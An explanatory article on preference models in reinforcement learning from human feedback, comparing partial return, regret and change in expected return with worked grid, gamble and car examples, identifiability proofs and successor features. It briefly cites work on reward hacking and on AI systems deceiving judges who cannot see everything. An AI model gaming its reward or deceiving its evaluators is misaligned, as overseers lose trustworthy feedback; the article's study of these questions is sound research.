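# Partial return or regret: what people judge by when they compare stretches of behaviour

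## Learning a reward function from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an AI system from people's choices between pieces of behaviour. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. A learning algorithm then finds a numerical reward that would explain the choices and trains the system to collect as much of that reward as it can. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) lists language models, simulated robots, video games and image generators among its uses.

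Suppose an agent, the system that acts, moves one cell at a time on a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal cell. In one stretch of behaviour, it starts five cells from the goal and takes two steps towards it. In another, it starts from the same cell and takes two steps away. Both stretches have a total reward of −2. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) open *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a pair like this and suspect that most readers will prefer the stretch that heads for the goal.

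The answer matters for training because the algorithm receives only the person's choice, not the reasons for it. Its designers have to assume a rule for how rewards lead to choices, which the algorithm uses to infer the rewards. The usual rule is that people tend to favour the stretch that collected more reward. Under that rule, if someone keeps picking the stretch towards the goal, they must think that steps towards the goal have a higher reward than steps away from it, but in this task the two have the same reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that a rule that describes people's choices badly can lead the algorithm to learn a poor approximation of the reward those people have in mind.

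### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$, here its cell on the grid, and takes an action $a$. The task then moves to a next state $s'$. This move is called a transition. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A trajectory segment $\sigma$ is a short sequence of states and the actions taken in them, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, ending in a state.

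Transitions on the grid are deterministic, so each action in each state always leads to the same next state. In other tasks they are random (stochastic), and the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans. If it keeps searching with a low battery, it may finish the search or run out of power and need a rescue.

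The reward function $r(s, a, s')$ gives a number to each transition. For the can-collecting robot that number is 1 per can and −3 per rescue. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from now on:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives figures for $\gamma = 0.99$: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does slightly better by finishing sooner. Only the immediate reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, and there is no discounting when $\gamma = 1$. Without discounting, a robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise gets the same return whether it escapes early or late. Adding a reward of $-1$ per step makes an early escape better. Knox and colleagues mostly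 work without discounting, in tasks that, like the grid task, end in a terminal state after which all reward is zero.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Every policy has a state value, the return to expect from a state onward if the agent follows that policy. It also has an action value, the return to expect if the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy is one whose state value is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. Several policies may be optimal in the same task, but they all share the same values, for which the standard symbols are $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s, a)$. The two are linked:

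$$Q^*(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, a, s') + \gamma V^*(s') \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the possible next states. The optimal advantage is the difference between the two values:

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

It measures how much return the agent can expect to lose by taking action $a$ now instead of the best action. It is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one.

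On the grid, each step has a reward of −1, so $V^*$ is minus the distance to the goal, or −5 in a cell five steps away. Three actions from that cell compare as follows.

| Action, five cells from the goal | Reward | $V^*$ of next state | $Q^*$ | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell closer | −1 | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| Into a wall, staying put | −1 | −5 | −6 | −1 |
| One cell further away | −1 | −6 | −7 | −2 |

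The advantages differ even though the rewards are identical, because a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2, losing 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step needed to undo it.

### From choices to a trained policy

The grid task comes with a written reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot meant to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula would often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. People can still recognise a good attempt, even at a task they could not demonstrate themselves. But they cannot score every step, because a system of this type needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers, at OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore fitted a reward function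 to people's judgements and used it to score the system's behaviour.

Their procedure has become the standard pipeline. A policy acts in the task and produces trajectories, and the algorithm cuts pairs of segments from them. A person watches each pair as two film clips, one to two seconds long, and answers that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The algorithm discards the pairs that the person couldn't compare and stores the others as triples $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu)$. The label $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The two segments generally start from different states, and Christiano and colleagues concede that this makes the answers harder to interpret.

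The first stage of learning fits a reward function to the stored answers. This requires a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to the other under a given reward function. The fitting is ordinary supervised learning, in which the algorithm adjusts a neural network that outputs rewards until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. In the second stage, a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the fitted reward.

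Christiano and colleagues ran the two stages at the same time, so that people kept judging fresh behaviour as the policy changed. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the fitted function captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

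The method required little human time. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched the results of training on the true reward. The researchers also made 900 comparisons themselves, in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function.

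### The choice formula and the loss

Nearly all preference models in this field share one formula. It starts from a score $f(\sigma)$ for each segment, a single number that stands for whatever the person judges by, and turns the two scores into a probability:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}}$$

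The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to". The left-hand fraction is a Boltzmann distribution over the two scores, and the right-hand one is the logistic function of their difference. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and economists and psychologists call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the odds that one beats the other.

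The probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose the score is total reward and a person compares two segments of two steps each. One crosses smooth ground, with a reward of −1 per step, and the other crosses rough ground, with a reward of −2 per step. The scores are −2 and −4, so the difference is 2 and the probability that the person prefers the smooth route is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5. Doubling all the rewards would raise the difference to 4 and the probability to about 0.98, so the scale of the rewards also reflects how consistently the person chooses.

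Under the bare formula, mistakes become ever rarer as the gap between the segments grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 0.88 to about 0.84 and cap every prediction at 0.95.

To fit the reward function, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the stored comparisons:

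$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu)} \Big[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) \,\Big]$$

Each comparison adds a penalty that is small if the formula gave the person's choice a high probability and large if it did not. In the example of smooth and rough ground, the penalty is 0.13 if the person picks the smooth route and 2.13 if the person picks the rough one. Minimising the total penalty means finding the reward function under which the recorded choices were most likely.

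However, the loss is incomplete until the designers choose $f$, the score they believe people use to compare behaviour. The same set of answers can lead to quite different reward functions depending on that choice.

### The usual score and the first alternative

Christiano and colleagues took the score to be the segment's partial return, the plain sum of the rewards collected within it:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

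By leaving out discounting, they in effect assumed that people do not care when in a clip something good happens. They did not test whether people judge by the sum of rewards in a clip, and one of their own results suggests that people may look further ahead. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the game's own reward. The human judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which gave credit for points not yet scored in the clip, and the agent that learned from their answers did better than one with access to the game's reward.

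The pair from the grid shows how the assumption affects the fitted reward. If people pick the segment towards the goal nine times out of ten, the loss is lowest when the formula predicts 0.9, which requires a difference in scores of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Since the score is a sum of rewards over two steps, the fitted reward for a step towards the goal has to be on average 1.1 higher than for a step away from it, although the true difference is zero. A score that already accounted for ground gained or lost could explain the same answers without changing the true rewards.

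Partial return nevertheless became the norm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2017 paper with making the algorithm popular, and Assmus and colleagues found in August 2026 that most of the literature had assumed partial return. New work still does. For example, *PrefO2O* (October 2026) sums the rewards over each segment, puts the sums into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises the cross-entropy loss.

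Knox and colleagues proposed the first regret-based alternative in 2022. They kept the logistic formula and the loss but changed the score to the segment's negative regret. Regret is the total amount by which the segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. For the pair on the grid, partial return predicts even odds, while regret predicts a preference for the segment that heads for the goal. In May 2026, *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* listed partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models.

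## What partial return, regret and change in expected return measure

The three scores differ in whether they count rewards expected after the clip and whether they count luck. Partial return counts only the rewards inside the clip, including those due to luck. Change in expected return also counts how the clip changed the rewards the agent can expect afterwards, again including luck. Regret scores only the agent's choices, based on what the agent could expect from each one at the time.

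In many tasks, the rewards within a short clip hold little information. Knox and colleagues give the examples of chess, Go and soccer, where the reward stays constant until the end. Suppose a win in chess earns a reward of 1 and a loss −1. Every clip from the middle of a game then has a partial return of 0, whether it shows a winning attack or a blunder. A score must use state values as well as rewards to distinguish such clips.

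### Regret when actions have certain results

In a deterministic task, the regret of a single transition is the drop it causes in the best return the agent can still achieve:

$$\text{regret}_d(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = V^*(s_t) - \left[\, r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) \,\right]$$

The subscript $d$ stands for "deterministic", and there is no discounting for now. The bracket holds the reward the agent has just received plus the value of the next state. If the action was optimal, the bracket equals $V^*(s_t)$ and the regret is zero. Otherwise, the bracket is smaller and the regret is positive. The bracket can't be larger than $V^*(s_t)$, because that is the highest possible return from $s_t$.

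The regret of a segment with $n$ transitions is the sum over its steps:

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = \left[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\right] + \left[V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\right] + \dots + \left[V^*(s_{n-1}) - r_{n-1} - V^*(s_n)\right]$$

Every value between the start and the end appears twice. $V^*(s_1)$, for example, has a minus sign in the first bracket, where $s_1$ is the state the agent reached, and a plus sign in the second, where it is the state the agent left. These intermediate values cancel, which leaves

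$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big( \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) \Big)$$

So the regret of a whole segment depends on its rewards and on the values of its first and last states. In *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox describes the part in large brackets as the best possible expected return from the start state given the segment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues translated $V^*(s_0)$ for participants in an experiment as the "best possible score from start" and the bracketed part as the "best possible score given your moves". They called the difference, which is the regret, the "opportunity cost".

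The two segments on the grid from the previous section have the following scores.

| Segment | $V^*$ of start | Partial return | $V^*$ of end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

After two steps towards the goal, the agent can still finish with a total of −5, the best possible from where it began. After two steps away, the best total it can reach is −9, which is 4 worse. The step-by-step sum gives the same answer, since each step away has a regret of 2. Knox and colleagues report the same regrets, 0 and 4, for their own version of the pair. With a regret difference of 4, the logistic formula gives a probability of about 0.98 that a person prefers the segment towards the goal, compared with 0.5 using partial return.

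Partial return can also favour the worse behaviour. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but steers towards the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5, a crash has a reward of −100 and everything else has a reward of 0. The first clip then has a partial return of 0 and the second has −5, so partial return favours the first clip with a probability above 0.99.

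Regret gives the opposite ranking. The first car went from a state worth 0 to one worth −100, where the crash is unavoidable, so its regret is 100. The second car started in a state worth −5, where a scrape was the best possible result. It got the scrape and ended in a state worth 0, so its regret is zero.

The value of the start state matters because the two segments being compared often begin in different places. Suppose one agent on the grid starts two cells from the goal and takes two steps away from it, while another starts ten cells away and takes two steps closer. The first ends four cells from the goal and the second eight. Partial return plus the value of the end state is −6 for the first agent and −10 for the second, so a judge who used that sum would favour the agent that walked the wrong way. Subtracting each sum from the agent's start value (−2 and −10) corrects for the first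 agent's closer start and gives regrets of 4 and 0. Knox and colleagues considered the sum without the start value as a preference model, which they called "expected return", because they found it plausible that people might ignore where a segment began.

### When the result of an action is partly luck

The derivation above relies on each action having only one possible result. Knox and colleagues use a small task with a gamble to show what happens when an action can have more than one. The agent takes one action, and then the task ends. The safe action always gives a reward of 0, and the risky action gives 11 or −10 with equal probability.

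The risky action has an expected return of $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0.5$. The safe action's is 0, so the risky action is best and the start state is worth 0.5. All the end states are worth 0. The deterministic formula then gives a regret of $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ for the safe action, $0.5 - 11 = -10.5$ for a gamble that wins and $0.5 + 10 = 10.5$ for a gamble that loses. The best action can therefore have much more regret than the worse one through bad luck alone. It can also have negative regret, which should be impossible for a measure of how far a choice fell short.

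To repair the formula, Knox and colleagues isolate the part of each transition that is due to luck. This is the difference between what the action led to and what the agent could expect from it:

$$\text{luck}_t = \left[\, r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) \,\right] - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Luck averages zero over the possible next states, because $Q^*$ is by definition the average of the bracket. Adding it to the deterministic regret of the transition gives

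$$V^*(s_t) - \left[\, r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) \,\right] + \left[\, r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) \,\right] - Q^*(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) = -A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

The reward and the next state drop out, leaving only the state and the action. The regret of a segment is the negated sum of its optimal advantages:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

This definition works for all tasks. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, however badly the segment turns out, and positive regret otherwise. In a deterministic task luck is always zero, so the definition gives the same result as the earlier formula. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the same quantity with the opposite sign and calls it cumulative advantage.

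The uncorrected formula is still useful for describing a judge who does count luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a separate score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, and call it the change in expected return:

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

The change in expected return measures how much better or worse off the agent is at the end of the segment than it could expect at the start, counting the rewards it collected on the way. By the derivation above, it equals the negated regret plus the total luck. The gamble shows how the three scores can differ.

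| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Luck | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Risky action, wins | 11 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Risky action, loses | −10 | 0 | −10.5 | −10.5 |

When a person chooses between the safe action and the gamble that lost, partial return and change in expected return both score the safe action 10 higher, so the logistic formula predicts that the person almost always picks it. Regret scores the gamble 0.5 higher, which gives it a 0.62 probability of being picked. If the person instead compares the winning gamble with the losing one, regret gives even odds, because the agent made the same choice in both.

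A segment can thus be well chosen but turn out badly, or the reverse. Knox uses a lottery to distinguish the best decision from the best outcome. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a one in a thousand chance of winning 1,000. Buying it has an expected return of −1 and not buying has a return of 0, so the purchase has a regret of 1. A winning purchase has the same regret, although its partial return is 998.

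The same difference arises in longer tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle on a grid with tunnels. When the vehicle enters one tunnel, it comes out of another at random. Entering a tunnel is the best action far from the destination, because it may save many steps, but it is a mistake close to the destination, because the vehicle may well come out further away. The regret of that mistake is the same wherever the vehicle comes out, while the change in expected return depends on the exit.

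Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the choice or the result, and that their training or the way the comparison is presented can influence which they judge. They add that the uncorrected formula seems to suit people who judge by results.

All three scores also have discounted versions. Partial return then weights the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and regret does the same with the advantage:

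$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

In a deterministic task the intermediate values still cancel, leaving $V^*(s_0)$ minus the sum of the discounted partial return and $\gamma^n V^*(s_n)$. However, Knox and colleagues are wary of fixing a discount factor below 1 when fitting a reward function to people's choices, because research in psychology and economics has found that people do not typically discount the future at a constant rate.

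### When the scores agree

In a deterministic task, change in expected return equals negated regret. The two preference models therefore give the same probability for every pair of segments, so an experiment in such a task can't show which model people follow. It can only compare the two with partial return.

Partial return gives the same preferences as regret and change in expected return if the two segments also start in the same state and both end in terminal states. The segments then have the same start value and end values of zero, so only their partial returns can differ. On the grid, suppose one agent walks five steps straight to the goal and another takes seven steps from the same cell. Their partial returns are −5 and −7, and their regrets are 0 and 2. Both measures favour the direct route by 2, which gives a 0.88 probability of preferring it.

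It also works if both stretches of behaviour end in the same state, even a non-terminal one, because the end values again cancel. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* relies on this.

The 2025 paper used simulated judges for tasks such as setting pandemic lockdown rules and dosing insulin. Computing regret under the true reward function would have been extremely difficult and computationally demanding for these tasks, so the judges compared full trajectories by total reward. Because those trajectories began and ended in the same state, comparing them by change in expected return would have given the same judgements.

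Random transitions remove only part of this agreement. In the gamble, all three segments share a start state and end in terminal states, so partial return and change in expected return differ by 0.5 in every row of the table and rank the segments identically. Regret ranks them differently because the shared start and terminal ends don't remove the effect of luck from the other two measures.

### Other meanings of "regret"

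Regret in this sense is a quantity, not a feeling. Someone who took the gamble and lost might well feel regret, although the segment's regret is zero. Regret theory in economics, by contrast, describes people who, when choosing, anticipate the regret they would feel if another option turned out better. In bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs, cumulative regret is the total expected reward that the learner gives up by not picking the best option every time.

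Even within preference learning, "regret" has a second definition. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects to equating negative regret with optimal advantage. It defines negative regret as $Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^*(s)$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is the action value under the policy $\pi$ that produced the behaviour. Suppose an agent five cells from the goal steps towards it, but its policy will later take a detour that adds two steps. The first step has an optimal advantage of zero, so its regret is zero by Knox and colleagues' definition. By the second definition its regret is 2, because that definition includes the later detour.

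### What the judge has to know

A person can judge by partial return just by adding up the rewards in a clip, but judging by regret requires a sense of what the agent could have done instead. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model implicitly assumes people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, and that this is less true where people have less expertise. A beginner watching a chess game may not notice that a quiet move has thrown away a win, even though its regret is as large as that of an obvious blunder with the same effect. Knox and colleagues compare this to a common assumption in imitation learning, where systems learn from demonstrations, that people can demonstrate optimal or near-optimal behaviour.

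Assmus and colleagues object that the judge may not know the optimal policy and so cannot meaningfully estimate regret. Their score adds the rewards in the segment to an estimate of what the policy shown would earn afterwards, which a person can form by extrapolating from the segment. The score allows for limited error in that estimate. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return instead adds whatever reward the judge believes will follow the last state, whether or not that belief is accurate.

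## What each kind of comparison reveals about the reward function

Depending on the score the judge uses, even an unlimited number of comparisons may not contain enough information to work out how an agent should act. Knox and colleagues study this through a property called identifiability. In their thought experiment, a preference model and a true reward function generate answers for every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, with each pair appearing infinitely many times. A learner that is given the model's formula then searches for a reward function and discount factor that minimise the cross-entropy loss. Several combinations may fit equally well. The preference model is identifiable if, for every segment length and every true reward function, all of these combinations have exactly the same set of optimal policies as the true reward function and discount factor.

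The definition does not require the learner to find the true reward function, because different reward functions often lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which action is best. The definition also concerns only the information in the answers, which a practical algorithm may still fail to extract.

### Why regret is enough to find the best actions

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret preference model is identifiable. The proof relies on regret having a minimum of zero, which a segment reaches only if all its actions are optimal.

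A judge who follows the model picks the segment with less regret more than half the time and splits evenly between segments with equal regret, so with unlimited answers the learner can rank all segments from least to most regret. The segments at the top have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions. They also include every optimal action, because a segment that starts with one and continues optimally has zero regret. These segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, and a policy is optimal if it takes only those actions. Any reward function that fits the answers must produce the same ranking, so it has the same optimal policies.

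On the grid from the earlier sections, the top group of one-step segments is every step that brings the agent closer to the goal. Bumping into a wall and stepping away from the goal both rank lower.

The proof uses only the ranking, not the exact probabilities. It therefore works for the logistic formula, for other kinds of noise that favour the segment with less regret, and for a judge who never makes a mistake.

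### Partial return without mistakes

Partial return fails the test in three ways. The first occurs when the judge always picks the segment with the higher partial return. In the gamble from the previous section, the safe action gives 0 and the risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The judge ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss. If the prize drops from 11 to 9, the ranking stays the same, but the expected return of the gamble falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so the safe action becomes the better one. However many answers the learner gets, it cannot determine which of the two tasks it faces.

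A judge who follows regret prefers the gamble to the safe action when the prize is 11 and the safe action when the prize is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses. Judging by change in expected return has the same weakness as judging by partial return, because it also ranks the outcomes as win, safe action, loss in both tasks. A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, which the learner needs in order to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

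Knox and colleagues also construct a failure in a task without chance. Suppose an agent can end its task through a bad exit with a reward of −10, or finish by taking two ordinary steps. The two steps are the better choice if each has a reward of −4, for a total of −8, but the worse choice if each has a reward of −6, for a total of −12. Someone who judges one-step segments by partial return prefers an ordinary step to the bad exit in both cases. Longer segments of a fixed length do not solve the problem in general, because one can build a similar task with a longer route.

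Mistakes can supply the missing information, because their frequency reveals the size of the difference in reward. Under the logistic formula, a judge picks the bad exit over an ordinary step 0.2% of the time if the step has a reward of −4, and 1.8% of the time if it has −6. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons of this kind can be less ambiguous than perfect ones, but they warn that the result relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable for a method to depend on people's errors following one precise formula.

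Another test of the two models used simulated judges and small grids with gambles. Entering a risky cell ended the task with an equal chance of a win or a loss, and entering a safe cell ended it with a reward of 50. There were ten grids for each of four sets of payoffs, and the learner received 3,000 comparisons per grid. With regret, it found a near-optimal policy every time. With partial return, it did so on all the grids for two sets of payoffs. When a win was worth 1,000 and a loss −50, it failed on all ten grids, with or without noise in the answers. When a win was worth 100 and a loss −1,000, it failed on all ten without noise and succeeded on all ten with it. Noise can't be relied on to help when rewards are this large, because the logistic formula then makes most mistakes so rare that 3,000 comparisons are unlikely to contain any.

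### A constant added to every reward

The second failure occurs even with perfect logistic noise and unlimited data. Suppose the learner adds a constant $c$ to the reward for every transition. The partial return of a segment with $n$ transitions rises by $cn$. If the two segments have the same length, both scores rise by the same amount and their difference does not change:

$$\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r + cn\Big) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma_2} r + cn\Big) = \sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r$$

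The preference model then predicts the same probabilities as before, so the comparisons cannot determine $c$.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, because it adds the same amount to the return of every policy. It is also harmless in discounted tasks that never end. But many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, and there the constant can change whether finishing is worthwhile. On the grid, adding 2 to the reward of −1 per step gives a reward function that fits the comparisons equally well, but the agent now earns +1 per step, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

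Regret distinguishes them because a constant changes the state values. Suppose an agent is next to the goal and the discount factor is 0.9. One segment shows it stepping into the goal and another shows it bumping into a wall. The two have equal partial returns under either reward function, but their regrets differ:

| Reward per step | Regret of finishing | Regret of bumping into the wall | Probability of preferring to finish |
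|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| +1 | 9 | 0 | 0.0001 |

In the second row, the agent could collect a total reward of 10 by never finishing, so it loses 9 by settling for a single reward of 1.

Skalse and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about partial return, proving that noisy comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition exactly, including the constant. The results do not conflict, because Skalse and colleagues let the judge compare segments of different lengths. The judge can even compare a single transition with an empty segment, whose partial return is zero, and the answers show how far the transition's reward lies above or below zero.

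Knox and colleagues use a similar idea to repair the partial return model. They add segments in which the task ends early and set the reward for the remaining steps to 0. Suppose one three-step segment reaches the goal on its first step and another never reaches it. With a reward of −1 per step, their partial returns are −1 and −3, so the judge favours the first. With +1 per step, they are 1 and 3, so the judge favours the second.

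However, this repair adds knowledge about the task that the comparisons do not contain. It also assumes that people place no value on the time after the end, which may be wrong if finishing frees the agent for other useful work. Researchers have handled the constant in other ways, such as normalising the learned rewards or making every task run for a fixed time. Knox and colleagues object that the papers they reviewed do not discuss what these choices assume about people's goals. The constant is still a standard part of the theory. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* as the only source of ambiguity in ordinary preference-based learning, though they consider trajectories of a fixed length, where the constant does no harm.

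### The discount factor

The third failure occurs when each segment has a single transition. The discounted partial return is then $\gamma^0 r_0 = r_0$, so the discount factor has no effect on the choice. The comparisons therefore contain no information about the discount factor, although it can determine which policy is best.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now and finish, or pass through two steps with no reward and then receive 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$, so waiting is better. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 0.5, so the agent should take the 1. One-step comparisons by partial return have the same results in both cases, because the rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. Comparisons by regret have different results, because taking the 1 has a regret of 0.62 in the first case and 0 in the second, while starting to wait has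 a regret of 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

This failure is relevant to language models because the best-known work on training them from comparisons used segments of length one. Designers can avoid it by supplying the discount factor, and Skalse and colleagues assume in their proofs that the learner knows it. But the supplied value may not match the one the judge uses. In the related problem of learning a reward function from demonstrations, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a wrong discount factor can cause very large errors in the learned reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) instead presents a way to learn the reward and the discount factors together, from several experts who share a goal but plan over different periods. It reports that both are identifiable in many applications.

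The theorem for regret allows for an unknown discount factor but assumes that it is constant. People's discount rate tends to fall as the delay grows (hyperbolic discounting). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that demonstrations from such people generally do not contain enough information to find the right optimal policy. Their result does not cover comparisons, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the theorem to people.

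### What regret leaves undetermined

Unlimited comparisons by regret reveal the best policies for the task, but not the reward function. Suppose the grid gave a reward of 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for bumping into a wall and −2 for a step away. These numbers are the optimal advantages under the original reward of −1 per step. Under the new rewards, the best possible return from every cell is 0, so the optimal advantages are the same as before. Every segment therefore has the same regret under both reward functions, and a person who judges by regret gives the same answers.

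The two reward functions differ by potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each transition. Here $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns 0 to terminal states and a number to every other state. On the grid, $\Phi$ is $V^*$. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

Other differences between reward functions can matter if the task changes. Suppose the learner fits a reward of 0.5 to the gamble, win or lose, instead of the true 11 and −10. The expected reward is the same, so all the regrets are the same and the fit is perfect. If the chance of winning later falls to one in four, the true expected return of the gamble becomes −4.75 and the agent should play safe, but the fitted reward still gives 0.5 for gambling. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the learner's data depend on the reward function only through $Q^*$, as regret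 does, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the transition probabilities change.

Noisy comparisons by partial return would distinguish the two reward functions in this example, because they would show that a win is worth more than a loss. Partial return can therefore reveal more about the reward function than regret does, as long as the noise has the right form and the segments vary in length. Comparisons by regret reveal the best policies even when neither condition holds.

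All these results assume unlimited data from judges who follow the assumed model exactly. Skalse and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly in practice. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) finds that when judges cannot see everything that happened, even knowing their exact choice probabilities can leave the reward function ambiguous.

### Fitting a reward function under regret

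Under partial return, the learner can score a segment by adding up the rewards it currently assigns to each step. Under regret, it also needs $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which depend on the reward function it is trying to learn. Each time it adjusts the rewards, the best policy and the values of all states may change. Calculating regret exactly would mean solving the whole task again after every adjustment, and training may involve thousands of them.

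Knox and colleagues avoid this with successor features, a technique that *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) developed for agents that move between tasks with different rewards. It requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features of each transition:

$$r(s, a, s') = \phi(s, a, s') \cdot w$$

The vector $\phi$ describes what happens in the transition, such as whether the agent crosses rough ground or reaches the goal. The vector $w$ contains the reward for each of these features, and it is what the learner has to find. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the total amounts of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$:

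$$\psi^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

These totals do not depend on the weights, so once the learner has them, it can find the policy's value under any reward function by multiplying them by that function's weights: $Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \psi^{\pi}(s, a) \cdot w$.

Suppose one policy reaches the goal in three steps over rough ground and another reaches it in five steps over smooth ground. With rewards of 50 for the goal, −2 for a rough step and −1 for a smooth one, the policies are worth 44 and 45. If the learner changes the reward for a rough step to −1.5, the first policy is worth 45.5, more than the second. The learner can work this out with simple arithmetic, without planning a new route.

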